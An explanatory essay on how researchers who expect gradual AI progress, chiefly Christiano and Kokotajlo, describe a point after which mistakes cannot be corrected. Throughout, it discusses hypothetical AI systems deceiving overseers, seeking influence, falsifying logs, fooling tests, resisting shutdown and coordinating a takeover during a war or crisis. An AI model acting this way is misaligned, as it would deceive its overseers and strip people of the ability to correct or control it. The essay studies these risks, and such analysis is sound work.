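# How researchers who expect gradual AI progress still describe a point after which mistakes cannot be corrected

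## The single-moment claim and what gradual progress means

AI alignment is the work of giving AI systems goals and behaviour that their developers or users would endorse. Engineers usually make a technology safe by letting early versions fail and fixing what failed. Some alignment researchers think this method will eventually stop working for AI, because a capable enough system with the wrong goals could permanently take power away from people, leaving nobody able to correct the mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known version of this argument, and he expects the danger to arrive abruptly. Paul Christiano, Joe Carlsmith, Ajeya Cotra and others expect AI to improve in steps and spread through the economy before it becomes that dangerous, but they also describe a stage after which people can no longer undo what has gone wrong.

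### Yudkowsky's first critical try

In item 3 of *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (June 2022), Yudkowsky argues that alignment must work on the "first critical try" at running a system at a "dangerous" level of intelligence, because an unaligned system at that level would kill everyone. AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI with the breadth of human ability or more. He allows that people can gather all sorts of information beforehand from weaker systems, whose failures they will survive. With stronger systems, a sufficiently catastrophic error would leave nobody to learn from it. If people had unlimited retries, he thinks, they would find out within a hundred years which ideas work. He and Christiano have since disagreed over how much people can learn from the weaker systems, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's later essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*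 took up the dispute again.

His bar for alignment is very low. He counts the problem as solved if anyone survives, and he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. The objection that AI systems need not be perfect therefore does not answer his argument.

Yudkowsky argues that researchers cannot use weaker systems to observe problems that have not appeared yet. His example is an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its programmers, which takes some sophistication. Suppose this problem sits exactly in the middle of the order in which problems appear. Then half of the alignment problems of a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly everything, will appear only after AIs have begun to deceive their programmers. He admits that the middle position is a guess, so the figure of half is a guess too. His stronger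 point is that an AI that would overthrow its operators if it saw a clear chance of winning may not try until that chance exists. Researchers could try to provoke such problems early, in a laboratory, but Yudkowsky thinks this helps only if they foresee all the dangerous ones, manage to produce them, and find fixes that also work in the real case.

### Why people picture one system at one moment

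The picture of a single system and a single day comes from the material around item 3, which doesn't strictly require either. Each illustration in the MIRI essay begins with "something smart enough" to, for example, build nanotechnology, break onto the internet and pay a person to mix the ingredients, or hack enough computers to build a successor smarter than itself. In every case, one AI crosses a threshold. Yudkowsky's remedy likewise requires some developer to use an aligned AGI for one very large act that stops everyone else from building an unaligned one. His usual example, which he does not recommend, is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on.

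Yudkowsky had been blunter the year before. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is a chat log that opens with Yudkowsky going through Christiano's case for gradual progress passage by passage. His main forecast there is that the economy will keep growing at 5 per cent a year, and then "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

Carlsmith, a philosopher who was then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, rebuilt the argument in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) around the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. An AI has this advantage if it could disempower all of humanity by trying. On what Carlsmith takes to be the standard version, somebody at some point builds such an AI. Until then people were safe because no AI could have won; from then on they are safe only if the AI chooses not to attack. The first AI in that position is the first critical try. (He goes on to separate four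 kinds of decisive advantage, three of which belong to groups of AIs.)

Even the standard version has no sharp moment. Carlsmith notes that a takeover attempt has some probability of success, so successive AIs may have better and better odds without any particular one "getting" the advantage. The developers may not know which release is the critical one.

Yudkowsky also accepts that the technology can improve in small steps. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, he says that some part of the process can always be called continuous, but that abrupt things can happen anyway. One of his examples is the first nuclear reactor, which was almost critical an hour before it went critical. His most useful example is an AI that can hide 95 per cent of what its actions mean. It expects to get caught, so it does nothing. An AI that is only slightly better (he imagines that the gap might take two hours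 to close) is certain that it can hide everything, so it attacks. If he is right, problems can appear suddenly even when ability improves gradually, and the case for a point of no return does not depend on a sudden leap in the technology.

### Five things that people run together

A takeoff is the passage from AI somewhat stronger than today's to AI far stronger than people. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls the lower level A and the higher, riskier level B, and separates five dramatic forms that the passage might take:

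- Fast takeoff: AI gets from A to B in very little time.
- Discontinuous takeoff: AI gets from A to B much faster than an extrapolation from history would have predicted.
- Concentrated takeoff: one actor or group comes out of it with far more powerful AI than anyone else has. The actor may itself be a misaligned AI.
- Intelligence explosion: AI speeds up the development of AI, and this feedback makes ability grow explosively for at least a while.
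- Recursive self-improvement: one particular AI improves itself, then uses its new abilities to improve itself again, and so on.

A takeoff is fast if it takes little calendar time and continuous if it follows the earlier trend, so it can be both. Suppose some measure of AI ability has doubled every three months for five years, and B is sixteen times A. Getting from A to B then takes four doublings, or one year, and anyone could have predicted this by extending the trend. If instead the trend pointed to forty years and a new method cut this to eight, the takeoff would be discontinuous but would still leave eight years in which to react.

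In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Scott Alexander compares AI progress that is continuous but fast to the face of Mount Everest. Every point on it is only slightly higher or lower than the point a millimetre away, but you still would not want to ski down it. He was writing about a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

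The remaining items on Carlsmith's list can also occur without one another. An AI that improves itself need not set off an intelligence explosion, because the feedback can fade. An explosion need not involve any AI rewriting itself, because many AIs could do the research together. Takeoff can be fast even without feedback if the world already has far more computing hardware than its AI programs can use well, since one better program could use the surplus at once. Several developers may also advance together, with none far ahead.

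Carlsmith had met people who assumed that AI could threaten humanity only through some combination of these five. He disagrees, and his own argument for the danger assumes none of them. In this debate, "gradual" means "continuous" and doesn't imply that progress will be slow.

### Christiano's measure of a slow takeoff

Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, proposed the usual yardstick in a 2018 post called "Takeoff speeds". A takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. If output doubles in *n* years, it grows by 2^(1/*n*) − 1 each year, which gives these rates:

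| Time in which world output doubles | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years (close to the recent pace) | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

In a takeoff that only just counts as slow, output could start at 100, grow by 19 per cent a year to reach 200 after four years, and then double to 400 in the fifth. Most of the increase would come in that last year. At an ordinary growth rate of 3 per cent a year, the same fourfold increase would take about 47 years.

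Small differences in growth can also decide whether a takeoff counts as slow or fast. If output grows by 10, 15, 25 and 40 per cent in successive years, it reaches 2.2 times its starting level, so the takeoff is slow if output then doubles in the fifth year. If the four rates are instead about 3, 5, 15 and 40 per cent, output reaches only 1.7 times its starting level before the same doubling, and the takeoff counts as fast, even though growth speeds up every year in both cases.

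The word "slow" has misled people. In his influential book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for one lasting months or years, and "fast" for one lasting minutes to days. On his scale, the five-year case above is moderate. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that Christiano's term really means "smooth", and that a smooth takeoff could well finish at an earlier date than an abrupt one.

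By historical standards, though, Christiano's threshold is a sensible place to draw a line. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) searched estimates of world output for doublings that were more than four times as fast as any earlier doubling. It found only two: one between 4000 and 3000 BC, and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming. The industrial revolution therefore counts as slow, and a fast takeoff would be the first in five thousand years.

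Christiano expects gradual progress because he thinks that before anybody has an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will have a slightly worse one that already transforms the economy. In a November 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, published as a transcript, he explained why the steps should be small. When a lot of money is at stake, many people work on a problem and make steady progress, so giant jumps are typically rare, though he admits exceptions. Yudkowsky objects that a forerunner with 95 per cent of the technology need not have even 10 per cent of the effect. His example is that chimpanzees have most of what a human brain has but have not travelled a tenth of the way to the Moon.

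Christiano was never certain of a slow takeoff, and he seems to have become less confident in one. He put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reports a recent conversation in which Christiano put the chance of a slow takeoff, by his own definition, at only 40 per cent. The report is second-hand, but if it is accurate, the best-known gradualist now thinks a fast takeoff is more likely than a slow one.

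That would not necessarily mean he expects AI itself to advance in leaps. The measure tracks the economy, and *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes how economic growth could diverge from AI progress. AI might improve steadily for years while making up too small a share of the economy to affect total output much, then quickly come to account for most of it. World output would then show a fast takeoff even though the technology had advanced gradually.

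### If failures start small

Gradual progress should give people practice at correcting AI systems. Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean that people notice an AI starting to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, and stop it from succeeding. In an easy case, a laboratory sees an AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. He argues that weak systems should provide plenty of such cases, since they are easier to stop and worse at judging when they will get caught. He calls these cases warning shots, meaning failures serious enough to reveal a problem but small enough to recover from. Examples would include an AI lying to its operators or trying to break out of a closed test environment. Researchers may also try to trigger warning shots under controlled conditions, and the earlier these occur, the more time there is to study them.

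Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance whom Carlsmith quotes, argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual and the problem is real, people should notice it well before it becomes catastrophic. They would then presumably stop building systems that "keep failing in this horrible, confusing way", and they would have time to work on solutions.

Jan Leike, who leads the alignment science team at the AI developer Anthropic, holds a current version of this view. "We can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models," he argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. Developers release a series of models, each somewhat stronger than one they already know how to handle, and can adjust their safeguards as they go, so nobody would have to get alignment right on the first try. Researchers who expect gradual progress accept much of this, including that early failures will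 probably be small enough to survive. But they still have to explain why correction would ever stop working.

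## Christiano: the point where a correlated failure of automated systems could not be reversed

Christiano (2019) argues in *What failure looks like* that mistakes could become impossible to correct because the institutions people would use to correct AI will themselves come to run on AI. He expects companies, police forces and governments to use AI widely before anything goes irreversibly wrong, and he describes how such a world could fail if nobody solves intent alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want. He rejects the stereotyped catastrophe in which one powerful, malicious system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. However, he accepts that events would look more like this in a fast enough takeoff, with the same problems arising inside one laboratory.

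Part I of the essay describes how people slowly lose the ability to steer society, and Part II describes a sudden breakdown that can follow.

### Part I: getting what you can measure

Trial and error works well for any goal where success can be measured quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep whichever works. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder, because no quick measurement shows whether the help was good. Similarly, reducing reported crimes is easier than preventing crime. Machine learning is a very powerful form of trial and error, so Christiano expects it to advance measurable goals much more than the goals people really care about.

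People will try to use this power by choosing measurable proxies for what they want. Over time, the proxies will stop matching what people want. Companies will pursue profit, which will eventually come mostly from manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Police forces will drive down complaints by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. Investors will still own shares on paper, but their advisers will manipulate them into thinking that their money has affected the world.

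For a while people notice these problems and fix the proxies. But as society gets more complicated, fixing them becomes too hard for human reasoning and requires trial and error, which again needs a measurable goal. A regulator might train an AI to find manipulative companies and score it by how well customers later say they were treated, but the companies' AIs can manipulate those answers too. Eventually, millions of systems, each pursuing some simple goal, together resist any large reform.

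In the scenario he calls "going out with a whimper", Christiano doubts that there would be any one moment when people agreed that things had gone wrong. Many would feel uneasy, and populist movements might demand reform without knowing what to reform. Some states might put on the brakes, but they would fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people would disagree about whether anything was wrong, since most people would be getting richer for a while and the forces taking control from them would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying.

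Several readers doubted this half of the essay. Tobias Baumann pointed out that human organisations already chase what is easy to measure, and asked why AI should make this worse. Christiano replied that current machine learning mostly consists of trying many things and doing more of what works, though he agreed that AI doesn't have to be like this. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, thought that people would also use AI to improve their own reasoning.

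Carl Shulman, a researcher who has often debated AI takeoff with Christiano, raised probably the most damaging objection. He thinks the halfway state is unstable. If people have fairly well-aligned AI, they will use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage. If they have already lost the power to undo it, they will lose nearly everything. Another commenter replied that a somewhat aligned AI might aim at the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment, so Shulman's approach works best if people can check the AI's solutions. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether checking a solution stays easier than finding one.

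Christiano conceded that Part I might not last long. He wrote that if somebody has built a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures most of a star's energy) by 2050, nobody may care much what happened in 2048 and 2049. He focused on Part I because he thinks it contains the last moments when people could still have done something.

### Part II: why influence-seeking systems would survive training

Training an AI model amounts to searching through a huge number of possible behaviors and keeping those that score well. Christiano worries that the search will turn up systems that seek to expand their own influence, as some bureaucrats and companies do. Such a system would score well, because doing a job well is a good way to get more responsibility. Its scores would look the same as those of a system that aimed only to do the job.

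Christiano was unsure how often training would produce influence-seekers. They could be common, because many goals would give a system some reason to seek influence and few goals match what its designers intended. But training changes a model gradually, and the model may learn roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Christiano thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thought it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried seriously to prevent it.

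One commenter, John Maxwell, objected with the example of an AI that learned to collect power-ups in a boat-racing game instead of completing the race. He argued that an AI that wanted influence would have finished the race to win its designers' trust. Christiano replied that he was mostly worried about influence-seeking that arises because training happens to select for it, rather than an AI that has some goal and works out that influence would help. That may be right, but it makes the claim hard to assess without experiments. Jan Kulveit, another researcher, suggested that influence-seeking might take extra computation, in which case developers could partly suppress it by rewarding models for using less.

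If influence-seeking takes hold, testing for it can make things worse. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem nice and straightforward, seeming that way becomes the best strategy for getting influence. Christiano compares efforts to suppress such behaviour to an immune system, which works only as long as it can outthink the influence-seekers. Once AI systems are more sophisticated than people, the immune system must consist largely of AI, and influence-seekers can get into it in the same way.

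### Why small failures may not lead to larger warnings

Early on, influence-seeking systems behave well. They make money for their owners, give sensible policy advice and try to help people feel happy. From time to time one fails badly. For example, an automated company takes the money and runs, or an automated police system starts seizing resources and defends itself when people try to shut it down.

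People deal with these failures and understand roughly what causes them. But they can't tell how large the overall risk is, and reducing it would be expensive without a good technical solution. Christiano thinks they may not respond properly until they get a clear warning shot. But if they are good at stopping small failures, they may never get a medium-sized one to serve as that warning.

He explained this gap more fully in a podcast interview, Filan (2021). Suppose an AI cares only about its performance reviews, and one week it earns a good review by fooling its overseer. The overseer finds out a week later and changes the training so that the AI loses marks for anything that looks bad within a month. This helps, because an AI that understands it will get caught has no reason to commit that fraud. If new problems appear, the overseer can lengthen the period again. The fix works on every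 failure seen so far, but the AI still cares only about its reviews.

The remaining risk is misconduct that nobody would discover within the period, or that would leave people unable to change the review once they found out. Nobody has ever seen such a failure, so it's easy to argue that it will never happen. Developers can adjust their safeguards model by model, as Leike hopes, but all their evidence comes from failures they survived, so the adjustments may fit only those.

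In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a workshop talk, Christiano (2023) considers an AI that wrecks a server and gets a low reward for it. The AI could learn not to do such things, or it could learn that if it does them, it must prevent humans from ever recording the low reward. It would avoid the penalty either way, and Christiano finds it very unclear which lesson training would teach. He worries that developers who punish all smaller-scale misbehavior will end up with AIs that misbehave only on a very large scale.

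Christiano also thinks that, if the problem is real, researchers will probably see clear evidence of it in experiments before it becomes dangerous. But people would have to see the analogy between a strange laboratory result and a real disaster, and then have the will to stop, and he wasn't confident that they would. He told the audience that if a language model threatened to murder a user's family, he would love it if everyone gave up on language models, but he didn't think they would.

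### Why behaviour changes once recovery is impossible

In Christiano's account, society eventually reaches a point where it "could not recover from a correlated automation failure", meaning one in which many systems go wrong in the same period because of a shared cause, whether or not they coordinate. Before that point, an influence-seeking AI that misbehaves will probably lose its position, because society still functions well enough to shut it down. Afterwards, it may be able to keep whatever it seizes. Its goal is the same, but good behaviour is no longer the best way to achieve it. The change can be as sudden as in Yudkowsky's example of the AI that hides what its actions mean.

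Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, questioned this step in the comments on *What failure looks like*. He argued that the systems with the most influence have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police one another and help prevent it. He compared them to world leaders. The world might not recover if every leader launched a coup on the same day, but that doesn't make simultaneous coups likely.

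Wei Dai, a computer scientist, answered that an AI might gain influence faster, or more surely, through a catastrophe than by following the rules. It might also fear that people would eventually unite and take back what they had lost. He doubted that such a catastrophe would need much coordination, since many Chinese commanders had become warlords in the same period without any strong agreement. Ngo replied that the difficulty of coordinating depends on how powerful each AI is. He thinks it would be difficult for enough of them to coordinate against the rest if each had about as much power as a company, but fairly easy if each had as much as a country.

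Christiano's 2023 talk partly answers Ngo. He compares an AI takeover to a revolt or a coup, in which joining makes sense only if enough others join. In one stable state, each AI behaves because it expects the others to defeat it if it doesn't. In the other, people have lost control, and no AI fears the rest because it knows they will take part too. An AI that would lose nine times as much from a failed takeover as it would gain from a successful one should join only if it thinks the chance of success is above 90 per cent. Nothing happens while every AI puts the chance at 50 per cent, but anything that pushes the estimate above 90 per cent for a few of them could start a cascade, since each AI that joins improves the odds for the next.

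So the AIs don't need to agree on anything beforehand, but they do need to have similar motives and interpret the situation in similar ways. Christiano expects them to, because he assumes that the most capable systems are all trained similarly and share the same flaw. If only some had the flaw, the others would keep opposing a takeover, and much of Ngo's objection would still hold. Ngo later became less confident in the scenario because the essay doesn't make clear whether AIs would have to control the armed forces, or only basic infrastructure, before a failure became irreversible.

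### Why a war or a disaster is the likely trigger

Christiano expects an unrecoverable failure to come during a war, a natural disaster, a serious cyberattack or some other period of weakness. If society's dependence on AI grows steadily while its ability to cope with trouble goes up and down, recovery will first become impossible at one of the low points. A country might survive a mass failure of its automated systems in an ordinary year, but not during a war.

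The shock can also start the failure. A few automated systems meet conditions unlike those they were trained on and go wrong. Their failures make conditions stranger for other systems, which then go wrong too. People panic, and the incentives that normally keep them doing their jobs break down. In the talk, Christiano adds that a war makes it harder to notice and respond to odd behaviour by AI, and gives cover for it.

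Christiano thinks a correlated failure of automated systems would differ from other collapses of complicated systems, though it might look like them at first, because it would leave behind many powerful influence-seeking systems that people probably couldn't get rid of. People could protect themselves by making a large, deliberate effort to depend less on machines that might fail, but they would have to do this before the disaster, and it could be very expensive.

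His account also makes it hard to say when the critical moment would be. In the single-moment version, the timing depends on the abilities of one AI. In his, it also depends on how many jobs people have handed over to AI, how similar the systems are, and when the next war or disaster comes, so a country could pass the point without releasing a new model.

### Leaders whose orders have no effect

The same loss of control could happen without any obvious disaster. As police forces, bureaucracies and armies become more automated, a leader's authority depends on a complicated system. Military leaders might issue an order and find that the system does not carry it out. They would probably panic and try to respond, but they would have to do so through the same system, and "at that point the game may be up". Christiano also thinks influence-seekers could carry out a bloodless revolution legally,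 or by deceiving people.

In the interview with Filan, Christiano compares humanity to a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, but nothing ever really happens. The rich person can't find out what is going on or whom to hold responsible. In 2021 this was his default picture of failure. He expected that people wouldn't push back very hard and that the world would "gradually drift off the rails". If people did push back, he thought the result would look more like violent conflict.

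In a later podcast interview (Patel, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano was asked about the typical bad case. He again described people slowly losing their understanding of the world, but he thought it reasonably likely that the failure itself would be abrupt. Either people would use the first obviously bad events to fix the problem, or they would be unable to and the failures would quickly escalate. This is compatible with his earlier account, since people might lose their understanding gradually and only discover in a crisis that they had also lost control.

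### The optimistic future reaches this stage too

The talk describes more concretely how much people might have handed over by then. AI systems design and run warehouses, factories and data centres. They write most of the world's code, handle complicated litigation, make most trades and would fight any war. People who still work in these fields need AI to tell them what is happening and advise them. Christiano considers this the most likely way for AI to lead to catastrophe.

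Christiano admits that most people already don't understand most of the systems they rely on, and that he couldn't explain how an Amazon warehouse works. But today some human understands it. Once nobody does, people can judge an AI only by its results, so they train it on them and reward whatever makes the results look good. They also find it harder to step in when something goes wrong. By then, AI systems do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, including ordinary law enforcement, because decisions come too quickly for people to follow.

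Christiano doesn't think this has to end badly. He expects that even in good futures, well-behaved AIs will keep the others in check, and that if all the AIs for some reason wanted to disempower humanity, they would probably succeed. When an audience member asked whether he meant that AI takes over even in his optimistic scenario, he said no. That scenario still includes a point where AI systems acting together could take over, but "you wait until you are ready" before reaching it. People would be ready once they had good reason to be confident that the AIs would not try, either because the worry had turned out to be mistaken or because somebody had solved the problem.

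The point where a correlated failure could not be reversed is the closest Christiano comes to Yudkowsky's "first critical try." Once AIs could take over by acting together, people are safe only if the AIs are not motivated to do so. Christiano expects people to reach this point unless they deliberately change how they deploy AI. They can still influence when they reach it and use the years before it to study less dangerous systems. Evidence that AIs could not take over today does not establish that it will be safe to keep giving them more responsibility.

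Another audience member asked whether people were already at this stage, since a failure of the power grid would kill a large share of humanity. Christiano agreed that people already depend on machines in this way, and that if all cars failed, that might kill everyone. His argument concerns the most sophisticated AIs, which could all fail because they are trained in similar ways. He thought that in early 2023 people would probably have been all right even if every deep-learning system had turned against them at once.

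He regards the claim that AIs might *want* to take over as the more striking one, and gives two reasons they might. An AI that wants high rewards might begin by flattering people, then write code that fools their tests, then falsify its logs, and in the extreme case help remove humans from power so that nobody can lower its score. An AI with some unrelated goal might behave well in training so that training doesn't change the goal, then take over when it can. Christiano called his conclusions speculative and put the chances at "tens of percent", so someone could accept his whole picture of deployment without thinking that a takeover is the likely result.

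### Shulman's objection about force

Shulman complained that the essay "systematically misleads readers into thinking" that no robot armies seize control of the world in its scenarios. By the time Christiano describes, any army worth having would be largely robotic, so AIs in conflict with humanity would have military force that people could not overcome, even if they united. An article in Vox had described Part I as a future in which people become irrelevant, and Part II as a breakdown after which machines go on giving bad advice. According to Shulman, the article had also interpreted "influence" as influence over other people's opinions.

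Christiano largely agreed. He had meant "influence" to include control of the military, and he accepted that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. But he didn't want to focus on robot armies. He expects failure soon after it becomes possible, and thinks there are easier ways for people to lose than a straightforward war between AI systems and a united humanity. Readers who picture such a war may think that unity would save them, when it would only delay the failure. Shulman replied that it is useful to know how people get onto a bad path, but that it should also be clear where the path leads.

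He seems to have been right about the wording. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* later complained that the essay's phrasing had led journalists to think a sudden or violent takeover was fairly unlikely.

Force is also part of why people might not simply switch the AIs off. Christiano was much more explicit about force with Patel, where one of his examples resembles an ordinary coup by the AI systems that operate a country's military. He thinks AIs could eventually stop people from turning them off, but that turning them off might become too dangerous much sooner. A country that relies on robots to hold off an invading army can't safely turn them off in the middle of the war, even if it has started to distrust them. People could therefore be unable to correct mistakes even while the off switch still works, because any country that used it alone would lose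 to its rivals.

### How likely Christiano thought it was

In April 2023 Christiano published a list of probabilities, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* reproduces. He gave separate figures for an AI takeover and for a future that people have irreversibly damaged in any way:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't take over, but they build smarter AI and a takeover follows later | 7% |
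| **Any AI takeover** | **22%** |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| People ruin the future in some other way during rapid technological change | 15% |
| **Irreversibly damaged future within ten years of powerful AI** | **46%** |

By powerful AI he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete. He warned that the figures were only best guesses, and that he might say 33 per cent one day and 66 per cent another. About a week later, Fortune (2023) quoted him as giving "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level, and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of a takeover in which many or most humans die. The first figure is close to his 46 per cent. The second is lower than his figure for all takeovers because he thinks people may survive one. His list gives an 11 per cent chance of a takeover that kills most humans, about half the chance of any takeover.

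Slightly more than half of the 46 per cent doesn't involve a takeover. Christiano had in mind wars, terrorism, and people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments they can't take back. Solving intent alignment would not necessarily prevent any of these.

The figures assume that people will try to avoid a takeover. In the discussion below his list, Christiano said that if nobody tried, he would raise his probability of a takeover by AI systems that humans build from 15 per cent to about 50. He thought "no effort" was hard to define, but the comparison suggests that he expects people to prevent most of the takeovers that would otherwise happen.

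## Kokotajlo: the point of no return comes before any takeover

The efforts that Christiano expects to prevent most takeovers have to come in time. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for the scenario AI 2027, argues that the chance to act could end years before any AI is in charge. He wrote the essay because AI timelines (forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive) often came up when people were planning their careers.

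Kokotajlo thinks people should forecast the point of no return, when those trying to reduce AI risk "lose the ability to significantly reduce" it. This could happen before AIs have any political control, and even before anyone deploys a superhuman AGI. For example, a student who expects AIs to rule the world by 2045 might plan to train for a job in AI safety until 2038, expecting seven years of useful work afterwards. If nobody can do much about the risk after 2036, the student will finish training too late to do much about it.

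### Three ways to be too late

In Kokotajlo's first example, a developer has built a superhuman AGI that can act on its own, but still keeps it contained. Nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon have their own versions, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger. They will release theirs, and only another unaligned AGI could oppose those systems. The AIs might take years to conquer the world, but Kokotajlo considers it already too late to stop them, and the outcome would be much the same even if the first developer deleted its own AGI.

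Another possibility is that weak and narrow AIs spread through the economy and begin to drive a slow takeoff. Their abilities improve much faster than the methods for making them safe. Some people want to slow down, or at least keep AIs out of positions of power, but companies are making so much money that political opposition to these measures is too strong. The people who want them wish they had done more safety research earlier, or built a political movement when it would have met less resistance. This scenario resembles Part I of Christiano's essay, except that Kokotajlo's AIs don't have to manipulate anyone.

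The last example involves AI that is good at persuasion but not much else, and no AI in it is capable of taking over. Ideological factions have more money and data than the people worried about AI, so they also have better persuasion tools. Politics becomes so tribal that there is no hope of getting governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously. Alternatively, the people working on AI risk fall out with one another, or get worse at seeking the truth.

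None of these scenarios requires a fast takeoff. Kokotajlo explicitly places the entrenched AIs in a slow one, and the persuasion tools cause harm before any takeoff, fast or slow. The contained AGI is a problem if rivals catch up before anyone can align it or persuade the rivals to stop. If they are six months behind and persuading them would take two years, it doesn't matter whether AI took three years or thirty to reach that point. Gradual progress could even make this problem more likely, because it tends to leave several developers close together.

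A slower takeoff still gives people more time to work on alignment and win political support, which might help them avoid all three situations.

### Growth may come too late to serve as a warning

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, published two months later, Kokotajlo used the idea to argue against Christiano's economic measure of takeoff. The abilities AI needs to speed up the economy may differ from those it needs to cause a point of no return, and each set takes time to have its effect. He sees no good reason to expect the two effects to arrive together, and he thinks the point of no return could easily come first.

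AI might help a political faction gain power before it automates much of the economy. Widespread automation requires AI to be cheaper than human workers, but a faction might find it worthwhile to run a single very clever AI for a million dollars a day. Companies also need time to design products and build factories, whereas Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years.

Kokotajlo thinks an unaligned AI wins if it can neutralise its opponents, which it may be able to do before it conquers anything. In 2020 he described these opponents as a tiny group of researchers and "weirdos" who write blog posts. If the method meant to align the AI has failed, the AI only has to convince powerful people that it worked, and plenty of respected people would probably already be saying so.

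He also describes a case that would pass Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. A government takes over the country's major computing centres and builds a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI is too expensive to change the economy much, but clever enough to neutralise its opposition. Growth then picks up slowly, because computing power is scarce and the AGI still has to get around various restrictions. World output doubles in four years before it doubles in one, but by then it is too late to correct the AGI. The case shows that steady growth doesn't guarantee time for correction, but it doesn't show that this outcome is likely.

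Kokotajlo uses European colonialism as a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. World output was still on roughly its old trend, and growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. Kokotajlo thinks that by 1700 non-Western peoples could do little to change who would dominate the world. He warns against relying heavily on the analogy. His more careful claim is that changing the outcome would have been much harder in 1700 than in 1000 or 1500, which doesn't give a specific date for the point of no return.

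In a later review of his own post, Kokotajlo wrote that most of the risk from AI comes from scenarios in which the point of no return arrives before economic growth accelerates. If he is right, people who wait for economic evidence of a takeoff before acting will usually act too late.

### Ord's comparison with climate change

Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who made much the same point about existential catastrophes in general. For example, the effects of climate change are so delayed that people could pass the point of no return long before the worst damage. Ord concludes that people should focus on "the time when you can do something about it" rather than the time of the event.

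The comparison with climate change works well for the delay between losing control and suffering the harm, but less well for what makes the loss permanent. Greenhouse gases already in the atmosphere keep trapping heat whatever people later decide. When AI is entrenched in the economy, or persuasion tools have ruined public debate, the obstacle is that too few people want to act, and they could change their minds. A government that ignores every warning this year might respond to a frightening accident next year, as long as it still controls the data centres.

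Kokotajlo's definition therefore includes situations that Christiano's does not. Christiano describes people eventually being unable to recover even if they all wanted to, whereas Kokotajlo's definition only requires that the people who want to prevent a disaster can't get anyone else to help.

### How sharp the point is

A commenter on *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* accepted that people have to act before the harm arrives, but objected to treating the point of no return as a fact about the world. If a one-kilogram ball falls towards a net, its momentum rises by 9.8 units each second. A net that can absorb 19.6 units can stop the ball only during the first two seconds of its fall, while a net twice as strong can stop it during the first four. The time at which the ball becomes unstoppable therefore depends on which net is used.

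The commenter expected real influence to be much messier than this. In their view, people lost some of it when OpenAI launched, some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on alignment in 1960, and arguably some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. An AI takeover would happen on a particular day, but the date of the point of no return depends on what one assumes people could have done.

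Kokotajlo had partly anticipated this. His essay ends by allowing that control might slip away over several years, and that this may have begun years ago. The follow-up says that the point "probably" won't be a literal day. The commenter saw gradual loss as the underlying reality, which any date only approximates, and complained that Kokotajlo treated it as an afterthought. Another commenter defended the date as a toy model, comparing it to asking whether people fired at an asteroid early enough to make it miss the Earth.

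A small calculation shows how much the approximation can matter. Suppose people lose a fixed share *r* of their remaining influence each year. After *t* years they have (1 − *r*)^*t* of it left, so they reach a threshold *s* after ln *s* / ln(1 − *r*) years:

| Influence left at the "point" | Years to reach it, losing 10% a year | Losing 20% a year | Losing 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.6 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
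| 25% | 13.2 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 21.9 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| 1% | 43.7 | 20.6 | 9.0 |

Kokotajlo describes the point of no return in two ways. In the follow-up, it comes when people lose "most" of their ability to reduce the risk, which suggests a threshold of 50 per cent remaining. In his reply to the commenter, it comes when what little influence they have left "mostly dries up", which sounds more like 10 per cent. If people lose 20 per cent of their remaining influence each year, the second threshold comes about seven years after the first, which is long enough to affect whether a student should start a doctorate.

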